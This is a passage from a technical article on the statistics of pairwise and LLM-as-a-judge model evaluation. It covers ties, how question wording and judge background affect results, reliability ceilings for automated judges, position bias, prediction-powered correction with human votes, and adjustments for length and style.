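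The increase from 186 to 300 makes half votes look much less efficient than they are. The 186 counts only decisive judgments. With a tie rate of 21%, the evaluator would have to collect about 236 votes to get them. The 300, meanwhile, assumes that a tie adds as much noise as a win or a loss, when in fact a half vote adds hardly any. If t is the tie rate and δ is the margin among decisive votes, half votes shrink the margin to (1 − t)δ but also reduce the variance of a vote from about ¼ to about (1 − t)/4. The total number of votes to collect is therefore

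$$N \approx \frac{2.63}{(1-t)\,\delta^2},$$

which is the same as when ties are dropped.

In the team's earlier example, B received 432 votes, A received 368, and 200 comparisons were ties. B's lead is 2.26 standard errors whether the team drops the ties or counts them as half votes, provided the standard error accounts for the ties.

Lee's larger figure is correct for a forced choice in which undecided judges guess at random. Their guesses shrink the margin as half votes do, but they add the full amount of noise. A forced choice can still be better than a tie option if those judges have a slight preference that they would otherwise not report. For the team's 4-point margin and a tie rate of 20%, the numbers are:

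| Protocol | Undecided judges | Votes to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Tie option | Declare a tie | 2,050 |
| Forced choice | Guess at random | 2,570 |
| Forced choice | Lean toward B half as strongly as the others | 2,030 |
| Forced choice | Lean toward B as strongly as the others | 1,640 |

Forcing judges to choose reduces the number of votes needed only if undecided judges lean toward the better model at least about half as strongly as the other judges do. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) included a "no preference" option, contrary to an international standard for such tests, partly because earlier research had found that a tie option tends to give more precise results.

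Dropping ties also changes what the win rate means. Suppose the team tests two candidates against the same baseline. Candidate C wins 60% of its decisive votes, but 70% of its comparisons are ties. Candidate D wins 56% of its decisive votes, and only 10% of its comparisons are ties. C looks better when ties are dropped, but D leads by 55.4% to 53% when each tie counts as half a win, because far more people noticed an improvement. The speech study avoids this ambiguity by reporting two numbers: how often listeners had any preference, and the share who preferred one system minus the share who preferred the other. For the team's 1,000 votes, these would be 80% and 6.4 points in favor of B.

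Researchers disagree about whether ties indicate that two models are closely matched. Lee found many more ties between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.58 between a pair's tie rate and its margin. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no relationship between ties and the gap in two models' ratings across 106,000 battles. In a sample of 3,000, ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Lee's pairs come from 2023 and may include models that were further apart in quality, which would make a relationship easier to see.

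When Tang and colleagues ignored ties in updating ratings, their predictions of later votes became 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system. That supports ignoring ties for predicting votes, but the team has a different goal. If its users send many easy prompts, ties on those prompts are evidence that users often won't notice the new version.

A vote that both answers are bad is a different judgment from a tie between two good ones. As such votes become more common, an evaluation needs more votes in total to collect the same number of decisive judgments. In fourteen Arena pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If another 15% of votes were ordinary ties, collecting 1,642 decisive judgments would have taken about 2,360 votes at the earlier rate and 2,660 at the later one.

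### Which question judges answer

The wording of the question can change the margin as much as the choice of method. When Smith and colleagues showed workers whole conversations between people and two models, 70% preferred the fine-tuned model to the one that wasn't, but only 54% said it sounded more human. The first result takes 66 judgments to detect and the second takes 1,642. When workers chose turn by turn, the fine-tuned model won 93% of the time on both questions.

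The largest comparison of questions concerns images. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, had four models draw 282 prompts and collected over 700,000 votes on each of three questions: which image people prefer, which is more plausible and has fewer impossible-looking things, and which better reflects the caption. Their Bradley–Terry scores imply these win rates:

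| Question | Flux.1 against DALL-E 3 | Judgments for 90% power | Stable Diffusion against DALL-E 3 | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 55.3% | 950 | 47.6% | 4,700 |
| Plausibility | 56.4% | 650 | 51.2% | 17,000 |
| Match with the caption | 50.6% | 86,000 | 44.4% | 850 |

The best question for detecting a difference depends on which models are being compared. Asking which picture better matches the caption makes the gap between Flux.1 and DALL-E 3 almost disappear, but makes the gap between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 easier to detect. Stable Diffusion even leads on plausibility, although its 1.2-point lead on 282 prompts might not hold on new ones. People saw the prompt only when judging the match with the caption, so votes on the preference question show which picture they liked, which may not be the one the prompt's writer would have chosen.

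Evaluators sometimes combine several qualities in one question. Raters in *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) had to choose the image that "better satisfies the prompt while preserving overall visual quality." Each rater decides how to weigh the two, so a model that improves at following prompts but produces slightly worse images could win about as often as it loses. *EPIC* (2026), another study of image generation, asked about quality and prompt alignment separately and offered a tie on each.

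Separate questions can show gains and losses that a combined question would hide, but correcting for two tests raises the number of judgments each question needs by about 18%. *EPIC* had 600 ratings per baseline on each question, and none of its overall comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Even without the correction, and even if the ratings had been independent and free of ties, they could have reliably detected only margins of about 0.066 or more.

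The question also affects the number of ties, though less in the available evidence. In a collection of arguments described in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people declared ties in 14.4% of comparisons on logic, 15.6% on how well arguments contribute to a debate, and 17.6% on rhetoric. For equal margins, the highest of these tie rates would require only 4% more votes than the lowest.

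A specific question is useful when the team wants to know whether a particular change worked. If B's developers tried to reduce factual errors, asking judges which response is more accurate should give a larger margin than asking which is better. But a win on accuracy doesn't show that users prefer B, because they may dislike something else about it.

### Experts and ordinary readers

Judges with different backgrounds can reach opposite conclusions about the same texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and people with graduate training in creative writing imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Some AI passages came from ordinary prompting and others from a model fine-tuned on the imitated author's complete works. Then 28 readers who also had graduate training in creative writing and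 516 general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

The table gives the AI's win rate. The figures for prompted models are conversions of the study's odds ratios.

| AI passages | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
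| Fine-tuned | Better writing | 58% | 70% |

On writing quality, trained writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, while general readers preferred the prompted models' passages. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to the human ones, but the improvement from prompting to fine-tuning was 31 points among trained writers and only 13 among general readers. This improvement would therefore have been much easier to detect with trained writers as judges.

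The trained readers' votes may not be typical of experts, however. These readers had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have favored the kind of writing they had learned to produce. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers a broader explanation for such disagreements. It modeled readers' preferences from features of the texts and found that one group, mostly experts, gave more weight to a story's thematic development, expressive style and emotional course.

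Larger margins are a good reason to hire experts only if their preferences are part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 131 lay judges alongside 28 expert writers because experts aren't always representative of readers. A team building a tool for literary editors should ask editors. For a tool used mostly by students writing cover letters, 30 expert votes could clearly show what experts prefer without showing what the students prefer.

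Expertise also affects how to spend the budget. On writing quality for prompted passages, agreement beyond chance was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. If this agreement is treated as the correlation between votes on the same pair of passages, five votes from trained writers are equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes, and five from general readers to about 3.8. Collecting several votes on the same pair therefore wastes less of the budget with general readers than with trained writers. Low agreement among general readers means that one reader's vote is a poor guide to another's, but it is no reason to distrust their average preference.

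## Automated judges: scoring, order and panel size

A language model can judge responses for far less than people charge. At one cent per vote, for example, the team's 1,642 decisive judgments would cost about $16, compared with $5,300 at the rate Shaib and colleagues paid. When votes are this cheap, a team can collect enough of them to make chance error very small. But an automated judge may choose version B more often than other judges do, and collecting more votes from that judge measures its preference more precisely without correcting the difference.

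### The limit on a single judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to measure how much this limits an evaluation. The main study tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems, on prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set Anand built. Nine language models scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using the same general rubric.

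Anand treats each score as a sum of parts:

$$\text{score} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij} + \nu_s + \nu_{si} + \nu_{sj} + \nu_{sij} + e.$$

Here μ is the overall average, ν_s is the quality of the system, ν_i is how easy the prompt (or item) is, and ν_j is how generous the judge is. The terms with several subscripts are interactions. For example, ν_si is large when a system does unusually well on one prompt, and ν_sj is large when one judge likes a system more than the other judges do. The last term is variation between repeated runs.

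If the same judges score two systems on the same prompts, an easy prompt or a generous judge raises both averages equally and doesn't affect the difference. With n_i prompts, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error that remains in a system's average has a variance of

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right).$$

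Reliability is then the share of the variance in average scores that comes from differences between systems, σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_δ²). More prompts shrink every error term except σ_sj²/n_j. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, reliability therefore approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

On MT-Bench, Anand's estimates imply a system variance of 0.044 and a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. The reliability of a single judge is 0.46 with 30 prompts, 0.54 with 80 and 0.595 with 1,000, and it cannot exceed 0.600 however many prompts are used. A second judge raises this ceiling to 0.75.

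The ceiling depends heavily on which judges the evaluator accepts. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an older model, and a second copy of another judge run through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models from two companies, as the main panel.

| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges for 0.8 reliability | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges for 0.8 reliability |
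|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The judge counts assume 30 prompts and three runs, which makes the figure of 25 judges look worse than it is. With only 30 prompts, differences between prompts account for most of the error that a reliability of 0.8 allows. By the same formula, about five judges of the kind that requires nine at 30 prompts would be enough with all 80 MT-Bench prompts. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain, because Anand had responses to only 17 of its prompts.

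Reliability also depends on which systems are in the study. Anand's 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to current ones, and systems that are far apart in quality are easier to rank. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, compared with 4.5% among all 42.

For a team with two similar versions, the minimum detectable difference is more useful, because it doesn't depend on how varied the other systems are. Anand defines it as

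$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

When one judge is used from a pool of nine, 1.96 standard errors is 0.63 points on MT-Bench with 30 prompts, 0.54 with 80, and still about 0.47 with an unlimited number. These figures are optimistic by the standard used so far, since a test detects a true difference of exactly that size only half the time. For 90% power, the true difference would have to be about 65% larger.

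Anand found that confidence intervals computed by resampling only the prompts are 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow if the result is meant to hold for other judges. Dividing the calls among more judges reduces error more than repeating the same calls. On MT-Bench, the error is smallest with 30 prompts and four judges for a budget of 120 calls per system, and with 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080 calls. At every budget Anand examined, it was best to have each judge evaluate each prompt only once.

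### Changing the scoring instructions

Anand also scored responses to MT-Bench prompts with the benchmark's own instructions. These use a scale from 1 to 10 and give the judge reference answers for math, reasoning and coding. The table compares the two protocols on the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges.

| | General rubric, 0–5 | MT-Bench's own protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
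| Single-judge ceiling | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges for 0.8 reliability, 30 prompts | 18 | 3 |
| Minimum detectable difference, converted to 0–5 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The ceiling of 0.798 matches the one for six current judges only by coincidence. The drop from 18 judges to three is large, but the minimum detectable difference fell by only 8%. Most of the improvement came from the gaps between the systems' scores, which widened by about 40% according to Anand's figures. The rubric, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them widened the gaps.

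Small changes to the instructions can alter an automated judge's verdicts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had one model judge 500 response pairs twice, changing only whether it wrote its answer as a structured JSON object or as a bare digit. The two sets of verdicts matched on 47.2% of pairs, and nearly all the changes of winner went in the same direction. The order of the score options may also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats this as position bias in pointwise judging and balances it by rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each place.

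### Screening prompts for differences between systems

Better prompts can also widen the gaps between systems. For the fourth set, Anand wrote 71 candidate prompts, including some with false premises and some with several constraints to satisfy at once. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the nine judges, scored five systems' responses to each. Anand kept the 38 prompts on which the systems' scores varied most and used 30 of them in the main study.

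Screening raised the variance between systems to 0.456, about ten times the MT-Bench figure. It also raised the system-by-prompt variance from 0.286 to 0.474, because prompts that separate systems often put them in different orders. As a result, the screened set was no better than Arena-Hard with nine judges and only slightly better with six.

The results are less encouraging for the ten frontier models, where differences between systems made up 1.9% of the variance on the screened prompts, less than on MT-Bench and far less than Arena-Hard's 15.7%. The screening may have selected prompts that separate weak models from strong ones, which would not help distinguish two strong versions of the same model. Anand also acknowledges that the screened prompts don't represent what users ask.

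### Asking the judge for a preference

The low ceilings came from pointwise scores. In a smaller pairwise experiment, four automated judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, twice in each order. Anand removed incomplete data, leaving 11 systems and 19 prompts. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the models from 2023, it was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order.

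Anand concludes that the ceiling problem comes from pointwise scoring rather than from automated judging in general. Pairwise comparison plausibly raises the ceiling, since judges can disagree about what deserves a 4 and still agree on which of two responses is better. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because Anand compares the pairwise ceilings with pointwise ones of 0.600 to 0.798, most of which come from panels that included the weak judge. Six current judges reached 0.918 and 0.929 on two of the pointwise sets, so a comparison with the same judges and prompts might show a much smaller advantage.

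Even with a ceiling of 0.986, a single judge may be unable to detect small improvements. The systems' win rates against GPT-4o mini ranged from 10% to 87%, and gaps that wide are easy to rank. The estimated system-by-judge variance was 0.0011, so a judge's win rate for a given system typically differs from the judges' average by about 3.3 points. Even with unlimited prompts, a single judge could establish a difference between two systems' win rates only if it exceeded 9.2 points, so a 4-point improvement would be too small. The 9.2-point threshold is rough, because Anand's other estimates of the variance would put it anywhere from 5 to 13 points.

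### Position bias and judging both orders

In Anand's pairwise experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first than when the judge saw it second. The advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

Position bias differs in direction and size between judges, so an evaluator can't apply the same correction to all of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the first response won the majority of GPT-4o mini's votes on 21 of 29 questions. With GPT-4.1 mini it did so on 17, a result that could easily be chance. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second of two summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias.

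Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't show whether a judge is accurate, because the judge can repeat the same position bias each time. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to compare edited videos and found 83% to 87% agreement between repeated runs, but win rates changed sharply when the videos switched places.

Judging each pair in both orders removes the shift from the average. Suppose B's win rate without position bias is p, and being first adds h while being second subtracts h. Then

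$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p+h)+(p-h)\big] = p.$$

With Anand's 8.6-point gap, h is 4.3 points. If p is 54%, B wins 58.3% of the time when it is shown first and 49.7% when it is shown second. A team that always showed B second would see no improvement, and a team that always showed it first would see a lead of 8.3 points over 50%, more than twice the real 4 points. Averaging the two orders gives 54%.

Showing each pair once in a random order would also give 54% on average. The choice between the two methods depends on how often reversing the order changes the judge's verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each and, with ties disallowed, found flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Jha measured 24% to 45% with three other judges. A judge's flip rate can be much higher than its net preference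 for the first position, because some flips favor the response shown first and others the one shown second.

If a verdict flips when the order is reversed, each version gets one win and the result counts as a tie. When a share f of verdicts flip and the margin is small, judging both orders requires (1 − f) times as many prompts as judging a single random order, and 2(1 − f) times as many votes. At a flip rate of 24%, judging both orders takes about a quarter fewer prompts but 52% more votes. At 53%, it takes less than half as many prompts and slightly fewer votes. Since automated votes are cheap, judging both orders is usually better when prompts or responses are scarce.

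Neither method recovers the information lost to position bias. If the order determines half of a judge's verdicts, only the other half can show which version is better, and the average margin shrinks accordingly.

### Published gains and what papers disclose

Anand next asked whether published improvements are large enough for an automated judge to detect. The table gives the minimum detectable difference between two systems' win rates in the pairwise experiment, extended to the number of prompts in Arena-Hard (500) and AlpacaEval 2 (805).

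| Prompts | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.1 points | – |
| 500 | 10.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 805 | 9.8 points | 7.1 points |

Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. The median improvement was 7.0 points. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, 37 of the improvements (70%) were below the one-judge threshold, and 27 (51%) were below the two-judge threshold.

Anand cautions that the thresholds come from one baseline, one set of prompts and one group of judges, while most of the claims come from other evaluations. The thresholds are also meant for claims that a gain would hold up with a different judge. Many papers claim only that a model scores higher with a benchmark's official judge. For that narrower claim, disagreement between judges does not count as error, and the same variances give a threshold of about 4 points with 500 prompts and about 3 with 805.

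The MT-Bench comparison is closer to like for like. Anand found 17 published improvements on it, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a 0–5 scale. All 17 were below the 0.54-point threshold for 80 prompts. That threshold comes from the general rubric and the nine-judge panel, so the one for MT-Bench's own protocol is probably somewhat lower.

To see whether readers could check such claims themselves, Anand audited a sample of 320 of the 628 papers that matched five searches. In that sample, 227 papers reported using an automated judge to compare systems.

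| What the paper reported | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| The number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| The version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of presentation order | 15.9% |

The 84% in the last row includes pointwise evaluations, which have no response order to control, so not all of those papers made a mistake. A language model extracted the answers, and a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The model and the person agreed 88% of the time overall and almost always on whether a paper mentioned repetition, but less often on what counted as naming a version.

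Repeating a request to a judge can also fail to produce a new judgment. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated requests returned a stored response, because the service between Anand and the models was saving earlier answers. If Anand had not checked the response identifiers, Anand would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Anand's reliability measure shows whether another set of similar judges would give the same result. It can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. If all nine overrate B by 0.3 points, the formula counts the excess as part of B's quality, and reliability may rise.

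Anand checked this on SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest panel. The automated judges were also more consistent with one another than the experts were, but the goal was to reproduce the experts' ranking.

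Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human answers as the correct label. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for correlated votes then makes nine judges worth

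$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A test with pairwise preferences also gave about two effective votes.

Anand found that averaging k judges divides the system-by-judge variance by almost exactly k. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because Anand measured how far judges differ from one another, while Kohli measured how far they differ from people. A larger panel averages out the differences among judges but not the errors they share. For a win rate, the most harmful shared error is a bias toward one model, because errors that favor the two models with equal frequency cancel out across prompts.

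Some judges are also much better than others at telling models apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a discrimination parameter, γ_k:

$$\Pr(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } m \text{ to } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}.$$

If two versions' ratings differ by 0.2, a judge with γ = 1 prefers the better one 55% of the time and a judge with γ = 3 prefers it 65% of the time. Detecting the difference takes about 1,060 votes from the first judge and 124 from the second. A judge with γ near zero votes almost at random. In one panel of eight judges, Xu and colleagues estimated γ values from 0.046 to 3.511.

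In simulations, treating such judges as equal gave biased ratings, and more data only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values. On old Arena conversations with ten automated judges, the proposed method's ranking of 20 models correlated at 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the ordinary model. The proposed method moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although the confidence intervals for the top three models overlapped almost completely.

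The method learns which judges to trust without any human votes, so Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how well a judge separates models along the panel's ranking, not how often it is correct. If most of the panel prefers confident-sounding answers, a judge that strongly prefers such answers could get a high γ. They leave correlated errors to future work.

How often an automated judge agrees with people depends on which people it is compared with. Jha studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons among six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three automated judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority.

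The two groups nevertheless ranked the six models identically. Jha attributes this partly to luck and partly to the wide gaps between some of the models. Switching groups changed a model's win rate by about 1.9 points (one standard deviation), so two models 4 points apart would have about a 6% chance of changing places. With ten models over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change rank.

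*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests an automated judge against human ones by replacing one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and checking that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a small allowance. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when chance-corrected human agreement is below 0.2, as it was for most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

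A judge can pass the test even if its win rate is inaccurate. With 100 items and a judge that matches human votes 68% of the time, the estimated difference between the judge's and the humans' win rates has a standard error of 5.6 points, so a judge that overstates B's win rate by 4 points could easily pass.

### Correcting automated votes with human ones

Instead of trusting the judge or discarding it, the team can use a small sample of human votes to measure and remove its bias. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several versions. In the one called PPI++, people vote on m prompts and the judge votes on those and on n others. The estimated human win rate is

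$$\hat p = \bar Y_m + \lambda\left(\bar J_n - \bar J_m\right),$$

where Ȳ_m is the win rate among the human votes, and J̄_n and J̄_m are the judge's win rates on the two sets of prompts.

Suppose people prefer B on 52% of 400 prompts. The judge prefers B on 58% of the same prompts and on 61% of 10,000 others. The judge's 6-point bias toward B appears in both of its win rates, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The 3-point difference suggests that the 400 prompts happened to be slightly unfavorable to B. With λ = 0.37, the estimate of B's win rate among people becomes 52 + 0.37 × 3, or 53.1%.

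The choice of λ determines how much weight the judge gets. With the best λ and an unlimited number of automated votes, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what the human votes alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between a human vote and the judge's vote on the same pair. When both win rates are near 50%, ρ is about 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs on which they agree. For the team's 4-point margin, this gives:

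| Agreement between judge and human votes | Human votes for 90% power |
|---|---|
| No automated judge | 1,642 |
| 60% | 1,580 |
| 68% | 1,420 |
| 80% | 1,050 |
| 90% | 590 |

The 68% row is the most realistic for Arena. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes in about 55,000 Arena comparisons. Even millions of these automated votes would reduce the number of human votes the team needs by only about 13%. Giving the judge full weight (λ = 1) would make the result noisier than using human votes alone.

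A better judge could save more human votes, but disagreement among people limits the savings. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each response couldn't predict how one person would vote. Its ρ² would equal the correlation between two people's votes on the same pair. In the earlier example where that correlation was 0.20, such a judge would save only 20% of the human votes. Kohli cites a related proof that no correction can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

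Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of models from Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair and true win rates between 45% and 52%. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time using a random tenth of the human votes. Intervals based only on automated votes should have contained the true win rate 90% of the time, but in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair they never did. Intervals from PPI++ contained it close to 90% of the time in all six.

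However, the corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The usual formula gives about 24 to 26 points for the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the automated votes seem to have added no precision. The judges agreed with people too rarely on these closely matched models to narrow the intervals. The test therefore shows that the correction protects against a biased judge, but not that it saves human effort.

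Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend the method to leaderboards that choose which models to compare based on earlier votes. They weight each human vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair, so that heavily sampled pairs don't dominate. In tests with ten models, 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 additional prompts for the judge, their intervals were 19% narrower than with the human votes alone, a reduction that would otherwise require about 50% more human votes. They confirmed the best model in 74% of trials, compared with 52% without the judge. For at least one pair of models, intervals from the judge alone were wrong in every trial.

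The savings would probably be smaller with real voters, because a reward model supplied the "human" votes in these tests. It always gives the same verdict on the same pair of responses, whereas people disagree, and that disagreement limits how much a judge can help. Sargent and colleagues also prove that when human preferences are noisy, a platform can't estimate the win rate between two models with the usual precision if it lets the rate of human votes on that pair fall to zero, however good the automated judge is.

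## Preferences driven by length and style

Suppose the team's version B beats version A by 8 points, a margin that takes only about 410 judgments to detect. The developers had worked on B's factual accuracy, but B also writes longer responses, with more headings and bullet points. Raters do prefer B, but their preference may have little to do with accuracy.

Length alone can produce a large margin in win rate. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and AlpacaEval's automated judge preferred those responses to the model's ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they asked for concise responses instead, the win rate fell to 22.9%. A team could use about 130 judgments to detect the 14.3-point gain over 50%, although the model had not changed.

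Longer responses also win more human votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built on votes from users of a chat application. A response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other response, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures overstate the effect of length if the models that write more are also better.

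### Why side-by-side display matters

Differences in length or tone are easier to notice when two responses are side by side. In the chatbot study by Smith and colleagues, a minimum response length gave a model a much larger advantage when workers compared two models than when they scored one model at a time.

Automated judges show the same tendency. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that judges favored wordy and authoritative-sounding text more strongly when comparing two texts directly than when scoring each one alone. They propose having the judge reason about each text separately before comparing the two.

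In an extreme case from speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) added a second of silence to both ends of audio clips. One judge's scores barely changed, but in direct comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 means no preference. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties. The high agreement Anand found among pairwise judges could therefore come partly from a shared preference for superficial features.

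### From a margin of 0.08 to 0.02

A length adjustment estimates how the win rate changes with the difference in length, then predicts the win rate for responses of equal length. In the simplest case, B writes as much as A on half the prompts and twice as much on the rest:

| Responses | Share of judgments | B's win rate | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 50% | 52% | 0.02 |
| B's is longer | 50% | 64% | 0.14 |
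| All | 100% | 58% | 0.08 |

The adjusted win rate is 52%. Detecting a margin of 0.02 takes about 6,570 judgments, 16 times as many as the raw margin of 0.08 requires.

Even 6,570 is too few if the team has to estimate the effect of length from the same votes. Only half of them come from responses of equal length, so the team would need about 13,100. For small margins, the adjustment multiplies the required number by

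$$1+\frac{m^2}{s^2},$$

where m is the average length difference between the two versions and s is its standard deviation across prompts. If B were longer by the same amount on every prompt, s would be 0, and no number of votes could separate the effect of length from B's other changes.

A leaderboard can estimate the effect of length from votes on many other models, which brings the requirement back to roughly 6,570. This reduction holds only if length has the same effect for A and B as for the other models.

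### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression to predict how often the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on instruction x:

$$\Pr(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the models' general strength, ℓ is the length of a response, and s is again the standard deviation of the length difference. The tanh function levels off, so an extra hundred words matter less when a response is already much longer than the other. The last term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

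The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate each instruction's difficulty, γ_x, from all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, keep the other terms as they are, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

The length-adjusted score estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as the baseline's. It is still a win rate, and a model compared with itself still gets 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was prompted for concise and detailed responses.

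The adjustment also changed the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |

The Snorkel model's 19-point lead over the older GPT-4 disappeared.

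Across 38 models, the length adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust its ratings for style, so the increase suggests that the automated judge had favored longer answers more than Arena's visitors did. The evidence is modest (p = 0.07).

Developers could also exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short responses and predicted a high win rate at equal length, giving an adjusted score of 25.9%, compared with a raw score of 3.7%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the adjusted score to 12.2%, which is still too high.

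Ordinary changes in length can also affect the adjusted score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its responses.

### Arena's style control

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, apply the same idea to human votes. They add four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

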